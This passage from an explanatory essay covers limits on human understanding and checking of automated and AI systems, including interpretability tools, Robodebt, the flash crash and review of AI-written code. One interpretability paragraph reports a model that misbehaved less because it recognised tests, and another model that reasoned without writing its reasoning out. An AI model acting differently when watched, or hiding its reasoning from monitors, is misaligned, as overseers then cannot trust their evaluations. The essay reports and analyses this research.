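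Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team had once aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this had proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

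*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to recreate the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activations are close to the originals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

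However, training rewards a description only for containing enough to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which popular interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the same method finds nothing in cases like these.

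Some researchers are much more optimistic. Nick Cammarata, who helped to popularise the idea of superposition and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was the wrong diagnosis. He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, and the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of the units he counted had one main job and only 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

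*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because labelling each neuron does not explain what the neurons do together. If Cammarata is right, language models are less opaque than most of the field believed, but they may still be too complex to understand as a whole.

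Low incentives alone cannot explain why these experts know so little. They have complete access, years of training and large budgets, and their employers would gain a great deal if they succeeded. The learning rule implies that they should be well informed.

Incentives still matter to some extent. A company could spend more on interpretability and less on building its next model. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. This resembles rational ignorance, but the work yielded little because it was hard, and the knowledge was still valuable. In the learning rule, g was too small to justify the effort, even though B had not shrunk. The resident who doesn't open the guide because she expects not to understand it is making the same calculation.

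The experts' difficulties do not show that understanding large models is impossible. Interpretability has no equivalent of the derivatives result, which concerns a precise task and rests on a precise assumption. Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that more ambitious goals could be achieved with time and investment. In Humphreys's terms, large models are opaque to experts now, but nobody has shown that they are opaque to every human who could ever study them.

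Experts can also understand a model well enough for one task without understanding much of the rest. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind cites this as a case where very incomplete understanding was enough. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more.

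### Robodebt, a simple rule that stayed hidden

Some of the worst failures of automated government involved systems that almost anyone could have understood. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight. The government divided each person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and treated any difference from the person's own reports as a sign that they owed money.

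Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging made it look as if she had hidden $1,000 each fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she would seem to owe $450 for each of those fortnights, or $5,850 in all. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government might demand the money.

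The arithmetic can be done without an expert or AI. The scheme's victims had strong reasons to check it, but their letters did not make the averaging clear. In Burrell's terms, the main obstacle was secrecy. Officials knew more than claimants. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

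Some people outside the government had identified the problem years earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind. Other claimants kept receiving demands for more than two years.

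## When speed and volume prevent understanding

A system can be simple and fully public, unlike Robodebt, and still leave people too little time to understand it. It may act so fast that events finish before anyone can react, or make so many decisions that nobody can examine them all, even though anyone could understand each one. Hiring more people helps when there are too many decisions to examine, but not when an event lasts half a second.

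### Events that finish before anyone can react

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then quickly recovered. Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described the fall, but staff at the two agencies, which regulate American futures and share markets, took until the autumn to explain it.

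A simple rule triggered the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to the official summary reprinted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling them protected the company against a fall in shares it owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. The rule did not factor in price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

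A rule that tells a program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume works only if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the traders who buy those contracts resell them immediately to one another, volume might double to 100,000. The program would then sell 9,000, although nobody wants to keep any more contracts than before.

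FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarised the regulators' timeline, in which the futures price fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. Just after 2:45, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, as quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

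*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) uses records from CME Group, the exchange company Donohue ran, to describe the next moments. The price dropped by more than 1 percent in about half a second, and almost half of that drop happened in five milliseconds. A blink lasts at least twenty times as long. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for another two minutes, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

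Nobody could have worked this out during those seconds, however much money they stood to lose, and it was hard even afterwards. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports more than a million trades by 15,422 traders in that contract that day. In June, Donohue said CME had found no trading in its markets that caused the fall in share prices, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released their final report on September 30. That final report traced the crash to the selling program. The explanation fits in a few paragraphs, so people could understand the crash, but they needed months to do it.

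Speed explains less about the first 13 minutes. Someone watching the price would have had time to stop the program, and WatersTechnology points out that the trader could have managed the sale personally. Before it started selling, the fund company could also have chosen a rule that took price into account.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or changing bookings with little supervision, can also act before anyone can object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about such systems and found that 37 clearly described how the system records what an agent does, but only 6 made clear at what point someone or something could step in. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not describe publicly. But a passenger whose flight an agent has wrongly cancelled needs a way to get the seat back,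 which even a perfect record of the mistake does not provide.

### Decisions too numerous to examine

Suppose the benefits office's model rescores each of the city's 50,000 claimants once a week, or 10,000 every working day. An official needs 15 minutes to read a file and judge whether its score makes sense. Reading every file would take 2,500 hours a day, so the office would need 313 officials who did nothing else for eight hours. It has ten, who can read at most 320 files a day, or about 3 percent.

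Whether the office leaves the rest unread by choice depends on whether reading them is worth the cost. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 scores are badly wrong, that a reviewer always spots a bad one, and that a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour. A 15-minute review costs $10 and has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a mistake. If each mistake does $500 of damage, a review prevents $5 of damage on average, so skipping the file is sensible. This is ordinary rational ignorance, except that an office is making the calculation instead of a voter.

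If each mistake does $5,000 of damage, a review is worth $50 and every file is worth reading. Skipping any one file is still sensible, because the reviewer can spend the 15 minutes on another that is just as likely to be wrong. But ten people cannot read all 10,000. A bonus might persuade them to work faster, but even if they doubled their output, they would leave more than 9,000 files unread. Hiring another 303 reviewers to read the rest would save the city more than it cost, if the city could find that many people who know how to judge a score.

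Some kinds of understanding are still possible at high volume. If the ten reviewers pick their files at random, an auditor can tell from one day's work whether about 1 percent or 5 percent of scores are wrong. But the reviewers would find only about three of that day's 100 bad scores, leaving the other 97 claimants with scores that are still wrong.

The reviewers could find more by using a cheap program to pick out the most suspicious files. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much such screening can help. Applied to the office, the share of reviewed files that turn out to be wrong can be at most about

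q + 0.59 × √(J × K / R)

q is the share of all scores that are wrong, K is the number of files the program screens, and R is the number that people review. J is how much the screening reveals, in bits, about whether a score is wrong. If J is 0.001, about an eightieth of what a perfect screen would reveal, the limit is 11 percent, so the reviewers could find up to 36 wrong scores a day instead of three.

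They may not get close to that. When people can review only a small share of the files, the gain is large only if some files stand out sharply from the rest. If the suspicion scores follow a bell curve, screening more files adds very little. You's analysis also doesn't account for people who try to fool the screen.

### Why unchecked work can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that whole economies will come to face the office's problem. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking depends on people:

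cost of checking = wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ experience of the checker

A mistyped date of birth may cause an error message within seconds, but a wrongly refused claim may not be discovered until an appeal months later. During such a delay, the checker is responsible for a mistake that nobody has found. Experience helps because an expert can often see that something will go wrong before it does.

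In the model, automating a task makes sense if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. People can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a set budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

For example, suppose AI can cheaply do 40 percent of an office's tasks, people can afford to check 50 percent, and 30 percent meet both conditions. The gap between the first two shares is minus 10 percentage points, yet 10 percent of the tasks are cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles AI's share to 80 percent. If people can still afford to check only 50 percent, and 45 percent of tasks now meet both conditions, the gap grows to 30 points and the uncheckable share to 35 percent. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that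 the risk comes from this uncheckable share rather than from the gap.

A firm can profit from using AI on such tasks because other people bear much of the damage. Suppose that deciding a claim costs the benefits office $10 with staff and $1 with AI, and that checking the AI's decision costs another $15. One AI decision in 100 does $2,000 of damage, an average of $20 a claim, of which claimants bear $18 and the office $2. Staff never make this kind of mistake. With checking, the AI would cost the office $16 a claim, more than staff cost. Without checking, it costs the office only $3, including the $2 of damage. The office therefore saves $7 a claim by automating without checking, while claimants lose $18.

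### How a choice not to train becomes an inability to check

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will reduce the supply of people able to check AI output. In their model, people gain experience through routine work or practice in simulations, and a share of that experience fades each year. If nothing else changes, total experience settles at the amount of practice per year divided by that share.

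Suppose that each year, staff at the benefits office do 10,000 hours of routine work and lose 10 percent of their accumulated experience. Their experience levels off at 100,000 hours. If AI takes over 80 percent of the routine work, their experience starts falling towards 20,000 hours and is just under 50,000 after ten years. By the model's formula, checking then takes twice as much effort. If that means a 15-minute review now takes half an hour, reading every file would require more than 600 reviewers instead of 313.

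The office might never notice when it went wrong. Each year it saves money by not training juniors, and for a while it can still find experienced reviewers. Ten years later it may badly want to check the files and be willing to pay for it, but its choice not to train has left it with too few people who can do the work well. If every other office has made the same savings, it cannot hire from them either. Even if it gave all the routine work back to people, experience would take another 16 years to reach 90,000 hours.

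Given the two costs, Catalini and colleagues derive that AI's share of tasks approaches 100 percent as computing power grows, while human experience limits the share that people can check. They also derive that less practice leads to less experience and costlier checking. But they assume that AI reduces practice, and that wages and the budget for checking stay fixed. They argue in words, outside the core model, that profit leads firms to skip checking.

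The core model also assumes that reviewers learn nothing from checking an AI's decisions, even after a year of doing it. This assumption seems too strong. A reviewer who learned even a little from each decision would lose skill more slowly than the model predicts.

As evidence that AI reduces practice, Catalini and colleagues cite Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline suggests that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but it is too early to know whether they will end up with fewer capable checkers. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice and better monitoring tools could prevent such a loss.

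### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, though AI may not have caused all of the increase.

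Colleagues usually review a change before it becomes part of the product. The number of changes grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent. This is much as Catalini and colleagues would predict, since production outgrew human checking and the company went ahead anyway.

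The harm they predict did not appear, at least not quickly. When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another change, called a revert. Reverts did not become a larger share of all changes. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if many of the new changes had immediately broken the product, somebody would probably have reverted them.

However, reverts can miss faults that take a long time to show, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Output rose steeply in early 2026, so many changes had only weeks or months to cause trouble before the study ended. In Catalini and colleagues' model, slow faults are the most expensive to check for, so the study could not test the most important prediction. The number of reverts can also grow even when their share of all changes does not. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer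 rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all changes rose by a factor of about 1.8.

The revert rate is even weaker evidence about understanding, because code can work without anyone knowing why. Developers who do not understand their product may also fail to notice that a change needs undoing, which would keep the rate low. A direct test would be to ask developers to explain a recent change, or to predict what would break if they removed it.

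The figures also don't show whether reviewers were unable to read more closely or chose not to. After output rose, the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. Most people could comment on more than three changes a month, so reviewers probably hadn't reached their limit. But they also had to double their own output, and the company's target counted finished changes, whether or not anyone had reviewed them carefully. If the target had also counted careful reviews, reviewers might have done more of them, or found they had no time to.

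## Raising the stakes to find out which cause is at work

The software company could find out why its reviewers commented on so few changes by paying them for each fault they caught. If they then read more closely and caught many more faults, they had been making less effort than they could. If closer reading caught hardly any more, they had probably been near the limit of their ability. This is a stakes test, which means raising the reward for being right and watching whether effort and accuracy both rise.

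The test assumes that each extra hour of effort helps less than the one before. For example, the resident appealing against the benefits office's demand for $5,000 must choose between two grounds, and without studying she has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right one. Suppose the scoring model is the simple one with fifteen facts, and every ten hours with the guide closes half the gap between her accuracy and 87 percent. She reaches about 74 percent after ten hours, 80 percent after twenty and 84 percent after thirty. Her understanding ceiling, the best accuracy she can reach on the task however much effort she puts in, is 87 percent.

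With the model that combines hundreds of facts, her ceiling might be just over 61 percent. Twenty hours of study would then raise her chance by one percentage point instead of twenty, so g in the learning rule falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Studying is worth $50 and still costs $400 of her time, so she doesn't study the guide. If the office demanded $50,000, studying would be worth $500. She would then study, but her chance of choosing the right ground would rise only from 60 to 61 percent.

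Her neighbour faces the simple model and a demand for only $1,000. Twenty hours of study would raise his chance by 20 points, but that is worth $200, so he doesn't study either. If the demand were $10,000, studying would be worth $2,000, so he would study and raise his chance to 80 percent. The two look the same at the lower stakes because neither opens the guide and both choose equally badly. Raising the stakes leads both to study for twenty hours, but only the neighbour gets much better at choosing.

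An experimenter who keeps raising the reward can also estimate where the ceiling is. Suppose a claimant facing the simple model may study for as long as she likes, and stops when another hour is no longer worth it. On the curve above, she will stop short of her ceiling by

10 × w / (0.69 × B)

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, B is the amount at stake, 10 is the number of hours of study needed to halve the gap, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If her time is worth $20 an hour and $5,000 is at stake, she studies for about 22 hours and reaches 81 percent accuracy. With $50,000 at stake, she studies for about 55 hours and reaches 86 percent. Each tenfold rise in the reward closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap, so her accuracy levels off just below the ceiling.

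School psychologists use a simple version of the test to decide how to help a pupil who is behind. *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions* describes how Duhon and colleagues (2004) offered pupils a reward for reaching a set level. Pupils who reached it probably lacked motivation and would benefit from rewards, while those who didn't probably lacked the skill and needed teaching. A classroom form, the *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, allows for both causes at once. It attributes the problem to motivation if the reward raises a pupil's score by at least 15 percent, and to skill if the gain is smaller. If the score rises by at least 15 percent but is still below the required level, the form attributes the problem to both. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but allowing for a mixed result is useful because a claimant could also be both unmotivated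 and near a low limit on what they can understand.

### Whether inability is only a very high cost

An economist might object that the idea of a ceiling is unnecessary, because every level of understanding takes some effort and a resident who cannot follow the complex model would just need a very large amount. The problem can be written that way. If the effort needed to reach a given accuracy grows without limit as accuracy approaches 61 percent, this description is equivalent to a ceiling at 61 percent.

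The choice of words does not change how she responds to a larger reward, though. If reaching 80 percent accuracy would take $40,000 worth of her time, a big enough reward will get her there. If she cannot get above 61 percent, a larger reward can only get her to study longer. The city could pay her to learn in the first case, but in the second it would have to change the model, the explanation or the help available to her.

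In *Feasibility*, the political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska (2016) draws a similar distinction for actions in general. She proposes that an action is feasible for someone if some conceivable incentive would get them to try it and they would then be likely to succeed. She uses G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an action is and how costly it is. Kissing a frog is easy but costly for a person who finds frogs disgusting. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult, but not costly for someone who likes the friend. A large reward would persuade most people to kiss the frog, but no reward would make an untrained host likely to succeed at open-heart surgery on a guest having a heart attack, even though there is a tiny chance of success by luck.

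The objection is partly right. The host cannot perform the surgery partly because the guest cannot wait, and for enough money the host might spend ten years becoming a surgeon. With unlimited time, many limits on people's ability would become questions of whether learning is worth the effort. But a claimant who must appeal by Friday cannot complete ten years of training first, however large the reward.

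### Survey questions that people could look up

Surveys regularly find that Americans know little about politics, and *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (Prior and Lupia, 2008) tested whether low effort was part of the reason. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, 1,220 people in a representative online survey answered 14 questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the length of a senator's term and John Kerry's tax plans. Prior and Lupia randomly divided them into four groups. Two groups earned $1 for each correct answer, and two earned nothing. Within each pair, one group had a minute per question and the other had 24 hours for the whole set, long enough to look up the answers or ask somebody.

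| Average correct answers out of 14 | No pay | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours for all questions | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Pay alone raised the number of correct answers by 11 percent, extra time alone by 18 percent, and both together by 24 percent, compared with the group that had neither. People with pay or extra time also spent longer on the questions. Both increases would be expected if low motivation had been holding people back.

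The money probably worked differently in the two time conditions. A minute is too short to learn much, so Prior and Lupia think the dollar led people to search their memories harder. Someone who knows a fact but doesn't make the effort to recall it for an interviewer is not ignorant of it. The 24-hour groups come closer to testing rational ignorance because they had time to find the answers. The dollar added only 0.2 correct answers in those groups.

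Even the best group in the study got fewer than six of 14 questions right, probably because a dollar was too little and not because people had reached the limit of what they could learn. A post about the study on the political science website Good Authority imagined a pessimist replying that most of the ignorance surveys find seems to be real, which is a fair reading of the scores. But everyone in the survey had internet access, and given a day, most people could find the length of a senator's term if they wanted to. If each answer took five minutes to find, the work paid at most $12 an hour, and a search earned nothing extra when the person would have guessed right anyway. Prior and Lupia suggested trying other amounts, such as one cent or ten dollars.

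### Puzzles that a month's income did not solve

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered rewards large enough to make that explanation much less likely. They gave each of 1,236 university students in Nairobi two kinds of problem, the first for a flat payment only and the second with a chance to win a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Most of the problems, which tested four well-known errors of reasoning, required no special knowledge.

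One was base rate neglect, or ignoring how rare something is. In one problem, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of the women who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. Students had to give the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Among 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it. The chance is therefore about 8 in 103, or roughly 8 percent, and most people guess far higher.

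In the card problem, four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number is green on the other side, and the student must turn over only the cards that could prove the friend wrong. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one. Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, though 10 comes to mind first.

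The last error was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a guess. Students saw a number that depended on the last digit of their phone number, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

Enke and colleagues also wrote more familiar versions of two of the problems. They restated the base-rate problem in counts of people, with a diagram, and turned the card problem into a check on under-age drinking in a bar. The last column of the table gives the largest statistically plausible improvement, which is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

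| Problem | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Change with the $130 bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, in percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, in counts | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
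| Cards, as a drinking rule | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. In the anchoring problems, students with the large bonus spent 24 percent longer, but the irrelevant number affected their guesses just as much. Across all the problems, the large bonus raised response times by about 40 percent, but error rates stayed between roughly 40 and 90 percent. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and Harvard students to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the small bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one.

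The evidence for a ceiling is strongest in the two abstract problems, where the data nearly rule out a gain of more than 4 points. In the familiar versions, the bonus may have helped a fair amount without the experiment detecting it.

Enke and colleagues suggest that performance improved on the questions with tempting answers because wrong answers to them are easy to catch. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. A student who slows down can notice this without needing a new idea. The other problems seem to require what Enke and colleagues call "the right way of looking at the problem", which more time does not reliably produce. Across the problems, an extra minute of work was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy.

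Rewording the card problem helped far more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred. With the same $1.30 bonus, 19 percent of students solved the abstract version and 59 percent solved the logically identical version about drinking. Presenting a task better can therefore raise the ceiling on performance. The students may have solved the drinking version by thinking about how people cheat, without grasping the general rule, but that would be enough for someone who only has to check ages in a bar.

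It is less certain that the students had reached their ceilings. With the large bonus, they spent an average of only 72 more seconds per question, and nobody used all of the 100 minutes allowed. Enke and colleagues could not tell whether students found further thought too unpleasant, expected it not to help, or were already sure of their answers. Average confidence was fairly high, between 4.6 and 6.2 across the problems on a scale from 0 to 7, and it barely changed with the bonus. Few people would give up a month's income to avoid ten more minutes of thought, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. Overconfidence is harder to exclude, because a student who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep working, like Friedman's voters, who believe they already know enough.

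### Looking things up and working things out

Prior and Lupia's questions had answers that people could remember or find, while most of the Nairobi problems required people to work something out. That may be why effort helped more in the first study, but the studies also differed in participants and rewards. Dewan and Neligh made a cleaner comparison by having the same 81 people do two tasks for similar rewards. In one, they counted between 38 and 42 dots on a screen. In the other, they judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. A correct answer gave them a chance, ranging from 1 to 100 percent, of winning $10 or $20.

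Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the results in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. They reasoned that if a person's capacity to learn about a task is fixed, her accuracy should not depend on the reward. People counted dots better in the highest quarter of rewards than in the lowest, by 23.6 percent of the maximum possible score. They judged angles no better in the highest quarter than in the lowest, and the largest improvement between any two quarters was close to 2 percent. People can count dots again to be sure of the number, but looking at an angle for longer does not reveal its size.

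Most of the other tasks Caplin and colleagues examined were more like counting dots. In one, people had to say whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. They were right 67 percent of the time when a correct answer gave them a 5 percent chance of winning $40, and 75 percent of the time when it gave them a 95 percent chance. So low accuracy in a task with little at stake is poor evidence that people are at the limit of their ability.

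In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), the economist Colin Camerer and the psychologist Robin Hogarth had found a similar pattern in 74 earlier experiments. Money most often helped with memory, clerical work and some kinds of judgment, but the most common result overall was no change in average performance. They treat a person's skills as a kind of capital, like a carpenter's tools, and argue that more effort helps only if the person has the right skills for the job. In one study they review, people who had seen a list of 28 accounting safeguards recalled 12.0 of them with pay and 9.8 without. When they only had to recognise the safeguards on a new list, pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8).

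Paying people for correct predictions can even make them less accurate. In another of the studies, people predicted which students had won honours, with the help of a formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66 percent right. Participants who earned ten cents for each correct prediction relied more often on their own judgment and got 63 percent right.

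A claimant at the benefits office faces both kinds of task. To find out whether the office lists her brother at the wrong address, she only has to look it up, and she will probably do that well once enough money is at stake. Predicting how hundreds of facts combine into a score is at least as hard as the cancer problem, so she might try equally hard at both tasks and succeed only at the first.

### What can mislead the test

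If accuracy does not rise, the reward may have been too small, or people may not have noticed it. Caplin and colleagues point out that people may be able to do better but decide that the usual laboratory payments are not worth the extra effort. Enke and colleagues checked whether their students had noticed the bonus by asking them to recall it afterwards. About two-thirds remembered the exact amount, and the results were very similar when the analysis included only those students.

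Higher stakes may also fail to improve accuracy because it was already high. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, people heard four digits and repeated them, sometimes adding one to each. A larger reward made their pupils widen, a sign of mental effort, but didn't make them more accurate, because they already got 88 percent right for a small reward. They had reached a ceiling too, but they were hardly unable to do the task. A person is unable to understand a system only if her ceiling is lower than the task requires, so an experimenter has to decide in advance how much accuracy is enough.

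The time people spend on a task captures only part of their effort. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people guessed the results of coin tosses in a task that rewarded close attention. Those with the larger incentive spent 12 more seconds on each guess and got 69 percent right, compared with 63 percent for the others. Ten extra seconds was associated with 3.2 more percentage points of accuracy, so the extra time accounts for only about four of the six points. People may also have concentrated harder. An experimenter who measured only time could miss some of the effort that a reward produces, and might wrongly conclude that people had not tried.

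A rise in accuracy can be misleading too, because people who are offered payment also find out that there is something to learn, as Gibbons argued. If many residents passed the city's $500 test on the scoring model, the result alone would not show whether the money or the news had made the difference. The city could separate the two effects by telling a second group about the model and the test without offering them money. If that group learned just as much, the news rather than the payment would explain the result.

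The experiments are also short. Camerer and Hogarth note that a typical experiment lasts one to three hours, while useful skills build up over days or years. They cite research suggesting that it takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours of practice, to become an expert at a difficult task. A student who fails the cancer problem with $130 at stake might solve it easily after a course in statistics, and a large enough reward might persuade her to take one. The Nairobi experiment measured only what students could do with the skills they already had.

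Finally, a group's average can hide large differences between people. In Prior and Lupia's one-minute groups, pay raised the scores of people with a moderate interest in politics by 32 percent, from 3.9 to 5.2 correct answers, but did not detectably help those with little interest. Or suppose the city runs a stakes test on 100 residents who all start at 60 percent. With a large reward, 95 of them reach 61 percent and five engineers reach 90 percent. The average rises only to about 62 percent, which makes it look as if nobody can improve much. But the engineers now understand the model well enough to advise the other 95 residents on their appeals.

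## Experiments on people who check AI advice

In most of those experiments, people worked alone. Someone who works with an AI system can also simply accept its answer, and researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance. An official at the benefits office who approves a bad score may have decided that the file was not worth reading, read it carefully and missed the mistake, or been so sure of the score that she never thought to check.

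### When it pays to accept a worse answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for a person who must either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She should accept if the AI's chance of being right is at least

P − λ/(γ + β)

P is her own chance of being right if she works on the problem, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. A right answer earns the reward and avoids the penalty, so if she is more accurate than the AI, she gains the difference in accuracy times (γ + β) by doing the work. She should accept the AI's answer unless that gain is bigger than λ, which is the learning rule applied to a single answer.

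Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent. Her effort costs 2 cents, and she gains 6 cents for a right answer and loses 6 cents for a wrong one. Then λ/(γ + β) is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, so she should accept any answer with at least a 63 percent chance of being right. Accepting the AI's answer earns her 2.4 cents on average. Working out her own earns 3.6 cents on average, or 1.6 cents after the cost of effort. She therefore accepts the AI's answer even though she knows her own would be more likely to be right.

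If the reward and the penalty are both 60 cents, the accuracy the AI needs for her to accept its answer rises to 78 percent. Accepting now earns her 24 cents on average, while doing the work herself earns 34 cents after accounting for effort, so she does the work.

Now suppose that she would be right only half the time working alone. The bar cannot rise above 50 percent however much is at stake, so she should always accept the advice. She will then be wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, but an experimenter will count each of those errors as overreliance.

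A stakes test would separate a person who could beat the AI from one who could not, but it can fail when someone overestimates the AI. Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent, as before, but she believes the AI is right 90 percent of the time. Raising the stakes gives her more reason to accept its answers, so she looks like someone who cannot do better. The experimenter could check for this by telling her the AI's true accuracy. If she then did the work herself and got more answers right, she had been accepting the AI's answers because she overestimated it.

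### A bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues tested their theory on 180 people recruited online. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or moved to a second screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI did better than people on ten of them, worse on ten and about equally well on the rest.

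Under the rule, a bonus of λ/P for each right answer that a person works out herself would exactly cancel the cost of her effort. In the first example, that bonus is 2.5 cents. The experiment compared three payment schemes, each worth at most £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to work on the photograph themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence only for photographs on which the AI was not confident.

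| | 6p per right answer | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
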